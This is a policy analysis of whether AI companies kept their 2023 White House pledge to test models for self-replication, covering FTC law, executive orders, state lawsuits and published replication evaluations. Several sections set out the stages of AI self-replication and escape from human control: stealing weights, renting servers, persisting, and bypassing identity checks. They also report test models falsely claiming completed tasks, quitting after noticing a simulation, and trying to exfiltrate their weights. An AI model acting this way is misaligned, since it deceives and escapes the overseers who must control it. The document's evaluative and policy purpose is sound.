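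The case is probably weakest on materiality. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with emails is unlikely to cancel because nobody checked whether the model could set up a copy of itself on a rented server. But the FTC presumes that express claims are material and treats safety as something consumers usually care about, so the company would have to show that the promise made no difference. It might fail if its customers were banks or hospitals about to give the model access to their networks.

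The company could also argue that the FTC has no authority to judge the promise. The 2016 statement applies only to commercial speech, the kind of speech the FTC can regulate. A pledge to a president about managing the dangers of AI looks more like a contribution to public policy, which the US Constitution protects more strongly. The argument would be much less convincing if the company's sales staff had used the pledge to win customers.

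Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, which the FTC can challenge without showing that a company made a misleading statement. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh the injury. Failing to run a test does not injure anyone by itself, so a claim of unfairness would become plausible only if a model copied itself and did damage that a test would probably have prevented.

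Even if the FTC won a case, it usually could not fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. It would more probably obtain an order forbidding the company to misrepresent its testing, with fines if the company broke the order. The company could comply by deleting its claims about self-replication, without doing any tests.

The argument therefore gives a careful company good reason to check that its public statements are true, but little reason to test. It works best against a company that says a lot about its testing, and hardly works against one that signed the commitments in 2023 and never mentioned the subject again.

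### Lawsuits and inquiries in 2026

No court is known to have enforced the White House commitments. Judging by the lawsuits of 2026, one reason may be that lawyers have had other material that is much easier to use.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the section on marketing relies on OpenAI's advertisements, its posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and its statement that safety is core to its mission. These claims reached ordinary consumers and concerned a product they used, so the state avoids most of the problems that a case about self-replication would face. Florida brought no federal claims, which shows that a company's promises can lead to a lawsuit under state law even if the FTC does nothing.

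Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The lawsuits mainly concern children and other vulnerable users, but two of the complaints quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* are more relevant here. Idaho's attorney general argued that OpenAI had misled the public into seeing it as a responsible company that puts safety first, and that this trust had increased its users and revenue. A lawyer would make a similar argument to show that a broken safety promise was material. Kansas's attorney general described AI agents that had hacked into other companies, deceived their users and written themselves new instructions, but the examples quoted from his complaint don't include agents copying themselves.

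Arkansas went furthest, asking for restrictions on advanced AI testing and on developing self-improving models until OpenAI has additional safeguards. The request has not been granted, but if a court agreed to it, OpenAI would have a heavier obligation than any the 2023 documents imposed.

The FTC's own inquiry is harder to assess because little about it is public. The agency confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News reported that the investigation had opened that summer (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). A senior official told ABC News (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026) that it concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, which is the language of Section 5.

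In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said the subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials and content about privacy policies. Because the FTC requested material on both safeguards and marketing, it probably intends to compare them. A case about the self-replication clause would need the same comparison.

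There is no public sign that the FTC is considering the 2023 commitments in its investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. The incidents in the news involved agents that escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. This is a failure of control, but it need not involve agents copying themselves. The Alabama attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI, announced in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), also concerned one of these attacks, on the AI company Hugging Face. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations or what action might follow.

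### The executive order's reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies. The section placed no direct duty on the companies themselves.

The duty applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. These are broadly capable models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One of the order's examples is a model that can evade human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests or added other safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

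Each company had to tell the government about its training of such models, who held the weights and how it protected them, and how the models performed in red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, had 270 days to write guidance for the red-teaming. Self-replication appears only in the temporary rule that applied before that guidance. Under that rule, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on lowering the barriers to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

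The subjects on the interim list closely match the first four on the July White House list, in the same order. The drafters very probably worked from that list and left off the fifth, societal risks. If so, the interim list is the clearest case of the July clause becoming law.

The resulting legal duty was weaker than it might seem, because section 4.2 did not require companies to test for self-replication, and a company that had run no test had no result to report. The duty might even have discouraged testing a little, since a company that found the ability had to tell the government. Still, section 4.2 removed the discretion companies had under the July commitments to decide whether disclosing a worrying result was responsible.

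The word "propagation" was new, and the order does not define it. The word suggests spreading across a network, as the Morris worm did, so it could cover an agent that installs its scaffold on many machines while the weights stay on one server. ARC's test of GPT-4 was about copies of this kind. Without the word, a company might have argued that they were not copies of the model.

The list was meant to apply only until NIST issued its guidance. Companies would then have had to report on tests based on that guidance, so the duty to report on self-replication would have continued only if NIST had included it. NIST published draft guidance on the misuse of such models in July 2024 and was still revising it when the order ended.

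### The Defense Production Act

An American president can impose new duties on private companies by executive order only under a power that Congress has already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies about the industries on which national defence depends. A company that wilfully refuses can be fined, and its staff can be imprisoned.

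Biden stated in the order that the reports would help "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Critics objected that Congress had passed the law to deal with shortages of goods such as steel and vaccines, and that the president was using it to regulate a technology without asking Congress. The administration could answer that it was only asking for information and that the armed forces would certainly depend on AI. Both arguments have some merit, because the information power is broad but a permanent system of safety reports would have stretched it well beyond a survey of suppliers. The order ended before a court ruled on the dispute.

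In January 2024, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report information, especially safety test results. In September 2024, the department proposed making the reports quarterly and said it had already run a pilot survey, but it never finished the rule. The Act generally requires the government to keep such information confidential, so the public has not seen what companies reported and cannot tell whether any of them included a result on self-replication.

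### How few models the threshold reached

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. For most language models, the total is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text.

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024, would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. The developer would have to train the same model on more than 80 trillion tokens to cross it.

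The duty would also not have applied to GPT-4, the model on which ARC ran its test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train it, a fifth of the threshold. Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 4.6 × 10^26, or 4.6 times the threshold. These estimates come from outside the companies, but an error of a factor of two in either would not change whether the model exceeds the threshold.

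xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, four weeks after the order ended. On these figures, the government had set the line high enough to miss the leading models of 2023, and a model clearly above it reached the public just too late.

The duty could apply before then, because companies also had to report "ongoing or planned" training. A company preparing a run of Grok-3's size in 2024 would have had to report it before the model existed, including how it would protect the training process against sophisticated attackers. The order also covered data centres with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips at their usual precision for training. At that speed, a data centre would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

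The self-replication item depended on red-teaming results, which planned training did not have. It could have applied before the order ended only if a company had a finished model above the threshold and had tested it for self-replication. This may have happened. The model could have been one the company was using internally, because the order, unlike the White House clause, was not limited to public releases.

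A computing threshold is a crude way to find models that might copy themselves, because a developer can make a smaller model much better at writing code and managing servers while staying far below 10^26 operations. But a company can calculate the number before training starts and has little room to argue about it. Companies have much more room to argue about which models are "overall more powerful" under the White House scope rule.

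Another measure in the order bears on copying, although it was aimed at foreign hackers. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such checks might have hindered an AI agent trying to rent a server under a false name. A separate reporting rule for cloud companies applied only when a foreign customer trained a large model. Running a copy requires no training, so a copy could have run on a rented server without triggering that rule.

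### Revocation and what replaced it

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Revocation did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under it. A further order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review all the resulting policies, regulations and other actions. The Commerce Department had never finished its reporting rule, so no permanent reporting duty was in force.

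The nearest successor is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asks companies, on a voluntary basis, to give the government 30 days to examine new models before they go to other trusted partners. The government uses a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and decide which ones are covered, so the order might not cover a model that was good at copying itself but mediocre at hacking. The report describes the order as part of a continued shift from AI safety towards AI security.

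Outsiders will have trouble finding out whether the new process covers self-replication. The benchmarks are classified. The administration was also keeping its rules for frontier models private when it met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

The government has not entirely given up compulsion. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That is a much stronger measure than a reporting duty, but it applied to only one model, and other companies cannot learn from it what they must test.

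### The G7 code of the same day

On the day Biden signed his order, the G7 published its code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The G7 asked developers to pay attention to a list of risks when testing their models. The item on self-replication uses almost the same words as the White House clause, including the quotation marks around the technical term, and adds the risk of models "training other models".

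| Text | Wording | What it asked of a company |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Give it significant attention when designing red-teaming |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | "self-replication or propagation" | Report the results of any tests already run |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Making copies, "self-replicating" or "training other models" | Devote attention to it in testing, as appropriate |

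The G7 code's addition of models that train other models covers a real gap. A model that could not access its own weights might still train a second model to behave as it does, for instance by writing thousands of sample answers for the new model to learn from. The new model would not strictly be a copy, but it might pursue the same goals. However, developers routinely use large models to help train smaller ones, so nearly every leading company has a model that trains others in some sense. The code does not explain when this becomes dangerous, so a company could not tell from it what to test.

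The code is voluntary, and "as appropriate" gives companies even more discretion than "significant attention". Its description of the risk nevertheless reappears in nearly the same words in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text that helps courts interpret the Act.

### Do the promises still stand?

The companies said in July 2023 that they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Whether that has happened depends on which regulations count.

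The best argument that regulations now cover the same issues as the White House commitments rests on the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Most of the important signatories sell their models there. These duties overlap heavily with the commitments on red-teaming, information sharing and security, and the White House did not specify that the regulations had to be American.

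California also passed a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was signed in September 2025 to take effect the following January. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order, which had been revoked eight months before the law was signed. A company could argue that Europe and California together have now regulated the issues it made promises about.

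The promises probably still stand. The White House wrote in the same document that it would pursue executive action and legislation "at home", and treated work with other countries as a separate matter, so it clearly had American rules in mind. There are still no such federal rules. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could point only to proposed bills and a discussion draft that would require or set out testing of AI models. California's law is American, but it covers much less than the eight commitments. It mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans, while the commitments also deal with watermarking, bias and research on social problems.

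Executive Order 14110 did not end the companies' commitments, because it covered only some of the same issues and required reports on tests without requiring the tests themselves. The change of president did not end them either, because the companies had tied the commitments to future regulation and said nothing about who would be in office.

The companies said only that they "intend" the commitments to last. A company may change its mind about a voluntary promise, and the text gives no procedure for doing so. It seems fair to expect the company to announce the change, because the public could not otherwise tell whether the promise was still in force.

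Anthropic came close to testing this in March 2025, when TechCrunch reported that the company had removed the commitments from the part of its website that described its voluntary promises. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had noticed the change. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would add a section to its site showing where its work matched them. The removal therefore did not withdraw the promise. If anything, the reply strengthened it, because Anthropic made it to the public in its own name, several weeks after the administration that had asked for the commitments left office. Under Section 5, such a statement is more useful than a signature from 2023.

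OpenAI was also still mentioning the commitments in June 2026, when its *A blueprint for a federal framework* said that frontier developers "have already adopted White House voluntary commitments". It presented them as something a federal law could build on, which makes little sense if OpenAI thought they had expired. The passage does not say that OpenAI still tested for self-replication.

### The White House accord of September 2026

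On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally" binding.

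The accord does not replace the 2023 commitments. It is another voluntary promise, not the regulation that would end them, and there is no report that the signatories agreed to drop the earlier text. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments signed the accord. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore cannot replace what those three companies and eight others promised in 2023. xAI signed the accord but had never made the 2023 commitments.

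The published summaries of the accord do not mention self-replication. The fullest of them, Business Standard's *US AI accord*, reports that companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The second requirement would cover a model that broke into a server to run a copy of itself or obtained its own weights without permission. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that set up a copy on a server its user had rented for it.

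The accord still improves on the 2023 text in some respects. Companies are to monitor models during training as well as after deployment, so models used only internally are no longer left out. An outside auditor or evaluator is to check whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board is to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. But the accord sets no common method of testing, and the companies choose their own auditors. An auditor who found good controls against hacking could approve them without asking whether the model can copy itself.

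The accord might also be easier to enforce under Section 5 than the self-replication clause. People can reasonably disagree about whether a company gave a subject "significant attention", but not about whether it has hired an auditor or set up a board committee. A company that falsely told its customers it had done these things would be misstating a present fact, and the FTC would not have to argue about what the promise meant.

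## How to check whether companies tested for it

The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out, so anyone checking whether a company tested for self-replication must rely on what the company chose to publish. This involves picking a release that the clause covers, finding its system card, looking for a replication test, and judging whether the test would have found the ability if the model had it. The last step is the hardest, because a company can run a weak test and truthfully report that its model failed it.

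### From a release to a result

The best release to check first is a flagship model that clearly surpassed GPT-4, because the company can hardly argue that the scope rule excluded it. Checking smaller models immediately raises the dispute about baselines.

A system card may come out months after the model, or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its card in August. It appears to have published no separate card for GPT-4 Turbo, which it had announced in November 2023 as more capable than GPT-4. In a case like that, a checker can only record "nothing found", which does not prove a breach.

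Companies have used different names for self-replication, so searching a card for that term alone can miss relevant tests. Anthropic used "autonomous replication and adaption", Google DeepMind used "self-proliferation", and OpenAI put its replication tests under "model autonomy". The sections on cybersecurity and loss of control may also include tests of part of this ability, even if the company didn't call it replication.

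Several companies have published accounts of how they keep the White House commitments. These accounts help a reader find documents but are weak evidence of compliance, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. For instance, Meta counted its public releases about its models' abilities and limits as information sharing, although the commitment concerns sharing with other companies and governments. Wang and colleagues had a better opinion of an Anthropic web page that lists every commitment the company has made and the actions it matches to each. The page makes clear how Anthropic connects its actions to its commitments, but they added that this does not mean Anthropic meets their standard.

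If a company's test is available to examine, the main question is how hard the testers tried to get the model to replicate itself. They should have used a version close to the one released, given it suitable tools, and prevented it from refusing. Ideally, they also fine-tuned it and set the warning threshold before seeing the results.

The number of attempts matters too, and a card that reports failure without it leaves out one of the most useful facts about the test. If a model can complete a task one time in ten, testers who give it ten independent attempts have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing only failures. With 100 attempts, the chance of missing the same ability is about 0.003%.

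### What counted as a test in 2023

Companies had a public example of a replication test within weeks of the July commitments. In August 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals released *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which examined how close agents were to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The British government later relied on this paper.

The researchers built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools that let them act on a computer, and gave the agents 12 tasks, ranging from searching a computer's files for a password to running a phishing campaign against a chosen target. Each task tested either a skill that an agent might need to escape, copy itself and survive, or a general ability to work through a problem without help. No task required an agent to carry out that whole process.

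The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. Since full replication would be harder than most of the individual tasks, this was good evidence that these four agents could not do it.

The result was much weaker evidence about the underlying models. Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning the same models could produce substantially more competent agents, even if the training wasn't aimed at replication. They also warned that their tests could not give good assurance about the next generation of models, such as one with a hundred times the effective training computation, unless developers ran further tests during training. A company that only repeated the 12 tasks on a finished model would therefore have missed an important part of their advice, which was to test during training.

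ARC Evals called the work a "pilot study" when it announced the paper in *ARC Evals new report*. It had public partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI at the time, so at least two of the July signatories could have asked it for help.

It was unclear how difficult such tasks should be. In *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an ARC Evals researcher writing in a personal capacity asked readers whether a proposed set of tasks was aimed at the right difficulty, "neither too early nor too late". If the tasks are too easy, a company will raise the alarm about models that could not keep running for an hour outside its servers, and if they are too hard, the first model to pass may already be able to replicate.

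### Why testers use parts of the task

Testers use closed environments, imitation websites and separate tasks because nobody can responsibly run the most convincing test, which would be to release a model on the internet and see whether it could spread. The model might have to steal, defraud people or break into computers, and a successful test would create the problem it was meant to detect.

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, has the clearest reasoning behind its choice of tasks. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a failure back to the events that could cause it. It concluded that to replicate itself, a model would need to obtain its weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to them while avoiding human control. The institute then divided each of these abilities into smaller ones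 until they were specific enough to test.

The institute claims that a model that cannot perform all these tasks probably cannot replicate, given the institute's account of what replication requires. It does not claim that a model that passes every task could combine them.

A good score on the separate stages can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model succeeds 60% of the time at each of the four stages, and a single failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all four is 0.6^4, or about 13%. An imitation website does not detect fraud, but real defenders can close accounts and disconnect machines, which would probably lower the chance further.

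But the same score can also understate the danger. If the model can try each stage three times, its chance of getting through a stage rises to about 94%, and its chance of completing all four rises to about 77%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is unrealistic because a model often repeats its mistakes. Still, they show that an agent that can retry unnoticed for a week could be much more likely to succeed than one that a cloud company bans after its first mistake.

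A model that fails a task may still be able to replicate if there is a way around that task. For example, it does not need to steal its own weights if its developer has published them, and if it cannot pass an identity check, it could use an account opened by a human accomplice. So a tester who declares a model safe because it failed at one stage has to show that the model could not replicate without completing that stage.

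Models can also fail for reasons other than inability. In the RepliBench tests, the AI Security Institute saw models claim to have finished tasks without taking any action, stop early despite instructions, and skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. Some refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. A score based on such attempts partly measures willingness, which a malicious user might find a way to change.

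### Anthropic's tests of Claude 3

Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, is a good first case for the procedure because it was the company's first model family with a strong claim to have surpassed GPT-4.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* has a section on its tests for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Anthropic wrote there that its scaling policy "overlaps substantially" with its White House commitments, so it is fair to treat these tests as part of how it kept them.

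Anthropic used five tasks. The model had to add a hidden weakness to a widely used piece of web software, train an open-source language model to misbehave when it saw a secret phrase, and steal access keys from an imitation of Anthropic's service. It also had to set up a fake version of the real service that would collect customers' keys, and write a program that used a language model to spread itself between poorly protected machines on a test network.

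Anthropic had decided in advance what would count as a warning. The model passed a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of its attempts, and it would reach the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five. This rule, given in the card, is more cautious than Anthropic's published policy, which referred only to a 50% aggregate success rate. A model could reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 6%, by succeeding in 10% of its attempts at three tasks and never at the other two. A model below the threshold could not average more than 46%, even if it always succeeded at two tasks.

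Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, failed at least three of the five tasks, which kept it below the threshold. It passed a simplified version of the fake-service task that did not require it to register a misspelled web address and put the service there. It also installed an open-source language model, got it to produce text, and fine-tuned a smaller model. Anthropic attributed most failures to invented facts, simple mistakes, an inability to fix errors, and a lack of persistence and creative problem-solving.

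These tests were considerably better than ARC's test of GPT-4 a year earlier. Anthropic used a version of the model that refused less often, gave it the tools each task needed, and tested over several rounds, including on a model very close to the one it released. Anthropic also described partial successes, so readers can see how far the model was from passing.

The card still has gaps. Anthropic sometimes began with easier versions of the tasks and ran fewer than ten attempts when the model made no meaningful progress. This is reasonable if failure on an easy version rules out success on the full one, but a model that succeeds only occasionally can fail every time in a small number of attempts. The section on ARA names no outside tester. Anthropic acknowledged that its results did not "comprehensively rule out risk" and that it could get better performance out of the model with more time.

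Only the last of the five tasks tested copying, and Anthropic gave no separate result for it. This is the biggest gap for anyone checking the White House clause. Readers can tell that the model failed at least three tasks, but not whether the self-spreading program was one of them. Even if the model had succeeded at that task, it would have spread a program that used stolen keys to call a language model, not moved its own weights. That is closer to "propagation" in Biden's executive order than to a model copying itself in the strict sense.

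### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind published its tests in the same month. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) tried out new tests on the Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-reasoning and self-proliferation. The company's researchers and their co-authors had used the term "self-proliferation" in May 2023.

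The team divided its self-proliferation tasks into milestones so that a model could earn partial credit. It also estimated how much expert help an agent would need to get past the points where it failed. These methods distinguish a model that fails at the last step from one that never starts, which a simple pass-or-fail score does not. Across all four areas, the team found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

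Google opened Gemini Ultra, the largest of these models, to paying customers in February 2024, and the paper came out in March. The tests may well have taken place before the release, but customers could not read the results until afterwards. The paper is separate from the main technical report on Gemini, so someone who followed the procedure but stopped at that report could miss it.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

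The most systematic check, by Wang and colleagues, covers all 16 signatories. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company one point or none on each, using only information the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which joined a year after the first seven companies, scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53%.

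Self-replication has no indicator of its own, so none of these figures is a separate score for it. It is one of five subjects that a company had to cover to earn the point for "Red teaming coverage of risks". A company that tested for the other four but not self-replication would lose the point, as would a company that tested for none of them. The indicator makes up only a thirtieth of the total, so a company could ignore self-replication and still score almost 97%.

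Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point. Wang and colleagues' short explanation of each score shows whether self-replication was the reason another company failed. They found no evidence that Amazon or Meta tested for self-replication or for the effects of system interaction and tool use. They wrote that Microsoft's red-teaming framework, PyRIT, did not include model autonomy and self-replication. Google lost the point only because its published red-teaming did not cover system interaction and tool use, so its zero does not mean that it ignored self-replication.

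The explanation for Microsoft is weaker than those for Amazon and Meta. PyRIT is a red-teaming tool, and a company can run tests that its tool does not include. The missing category is a good reason to withhold a point for published evidence, but it does not show what Microsoft's testers did.

Anthropic's point seems right, but it could also be better explained. The reason given mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not replication. The evidence appears under a different indicator, where Wang and colleagues noted that Anthropic had reported ARA results for Claude 3.5.

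The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%. The team attributed much of the disagreement to differences in how much detail companies published and, plausibly, to the vague wording of the commitments. Some figures in the paper also conflict. The average for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results, and Palantir receives full marks for it in the tables, although according to the text no company did. The individual scores and their explanations are safer to use than the averages.

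Relying on companies' own documents was fair in that each company controlled the evidence used to judge it, but this method rewards disclosure as well as testing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company that tested thoroughly and published nothing would get the same zero as one that did no testing. They also left out reports by outside testers, which can be the best evidence of how a model performed.

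### The seven original signatories

Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, which was not always the first release that the clause covered. The table below starts from the first release after July 2023 that the clause plausibly covered, if it is read as comparing new models with GPT-4. For Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft, the table relies on the evidence Wang and colleagues found.

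| Company | First plausible release | Replication test reported | Outside tester | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova Pro, December 2024 | Nothing found | Nothing found | None | No evidence of testing for replication or tool use |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Yes, five ARA tasks | None named | Failed at least three tasks | No separate result for the task about copying |
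| Google | Gemini Ultra 1.0, February 2024 | Yes, self-proliferation tests | None known | No strong dangerous capabilities, but early warning signs | Results published after release |
| Inflection | None clearly in scope | Nothing found | Nothing found | None | Little detail about any red-teaming |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | No specific test, according to the company | None | None | Anyone can download the weights |
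| Microsoft | Phi-4, December 2024, but doubtful | Nothing found | Nothing found | None | Evidence concerns a testing tool, not the model |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes, ARA tasks | METR, on general autonomy | No complete success in 100 trials | System card published after release |

OpenAI's entry would be worse if GPT-4 Turbo counted as the first release, though the company could argue that it was an improved version of GPT-4 rather than a new model.

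OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model never completed the autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) tasks in 100 trials, although it managed some of the steps. If the trials were independent, zero successes in 100 would make a true success rate above about 3% unlikely, but only for those tasks and with the tools OpenAI supplied. METR separately tested the model on many tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These skills are relevant to replication, but testing them does not replace testing whether the model can copy itself.

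Inflection may never have released a model that the July clause covered. The company presented Inflection-2.5, released in March 2024, as approaching GPT-4's performance. The clause does not cover a model that only approaches GPT-4, so the absence of a test need not be a breach. Phi-4 may also fall outside the clause, since Microsoft designed it as a small model. Microsoft also sold access to OpenAI's much larger models, and it is unclear from the July text whether Microsoft had to test those again.

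Meta's entry is the most serious of the four without a test. Its spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that there was no specific test. Llama 3.1 405B was roughly as strong as the leading models of its day, and anyone could download the weights, although running it took a server with several expensive chips.

The spokesperson's answer is also the most direct reply on this subject from any of the seven companies. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review asked all seven in 2024 how they had addressed each commitment, and all but Inflection gave brief replies.

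On this evidence, three of the seven companies reported testing an early flagship model for replication. All three used separate tasks in controlled environments, and none reported a model replicating from start to finish. These tests suggest that the clause was not ignored, but staff at all three companies had helped write the 2023 paper that recommended such tests, so the companies may have run them anyway.

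### What later tests found

In October 2023, the British government wrote that no AI system could persist, replicate and adapt in cyberspace. Its AI Security Institute has since tested more than 30 leading systems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute stated that average success on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

The 5% figure supports the government's statement about 2023. The 60% figure is a success rate on simplified tasks in controlled environments. It does not mean that 2025 models could replicate in the real world six times out of ten, or that they had completed 60% of the process. A model could reach 60% by doing very well at the beginning of the process and badly at the end.

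The UK AI Security Institute had tested seven leading models by the time it introduced RepliBench, its self-replication benchmark, in April 2025. The models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, renting suitable machines and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a test that required fabricated identity documents, and they struggled to get past realistic protections around model weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

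The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 when the AI Security Institute used only the hardest versions. The measure was "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only about 7% of the time has a pass@10 of about 50%, because 1 − 0.93^10 is roughly 0.5. The institute described the latest models as able to "reliably succeed" at many of the core tasks, but a pass@10 just above 50% would not justify the word "reliably".

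Pass@10 is still a sensible measure for an early warning, because a person who wants a model to copy itself can run it ten times and needs only one success. It is less suitable for predicting what one agent would achieve by itself if its first mistake alerted the defenders.

The AI Security Institute repeated the tests in the third quarter of 2025 with the five best-performing models. It reported that they were again strongest at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. The weaker skills are closest to the White House wording, which concerns whether a model can make copies of itself. A model that can rent a server but can't set up a working copy there has only prepared to copy itself.

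The institute added that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model would try to replicate spontaneously, and by December 2025 it had seen no evidence of such attempts. Eight months earlier, it had cited research in which models tried to move their own weights out of human control under certain experimental conditions. The two statements are compatible, since an experiment can be designed to give a model a strong reason to escape, but it would be misleading to say simply that models do not try.

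The public cannot use these results to check whether a particular company kept its promise, because the AI Security Institute presented broad trends and deliberately did not compare individual models or developers. Its report covers only models released up to October 2025, so it does not prove that the considerably stronger models of autumn 2026 still fail at the later stages.

Finding a replication result for those models has become harder, partly because some developers have stopped tracking replication as a separate category. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, the summary of tests under the company's scaling policy lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and "high-stakes misalignment risks", but not replication. The Claude 3 card named replication as one of three sources of catastrophic risk.

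Anthropic may still have run relevant tests. Tests of automated research may show whether a model can install and run other models, and tests for misalignment may include attempts to escape supervision. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model, Anthropic states in its online summary that "Autonomy threat model 1" applies. A reader can't tell from that label whether anyone checked if the model could start a copy of itself, and would need to look in the full card.

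Developers have a reasonable case for using the newer categories. Claude 3 could already install an open-source language model in 2024, and a much stronger model given its own weights and a suitable server could probably start a second copy easily. Developers would learn little about danger from testing that step alone, and may learn more by testing whether a model can get past security or hide what it is doing. But a company that takes this view could still report in one sentence whether its model can start a second copy, and readers checking the 2023 promise would no longer have to infer the answer from tests designed for other purposes.
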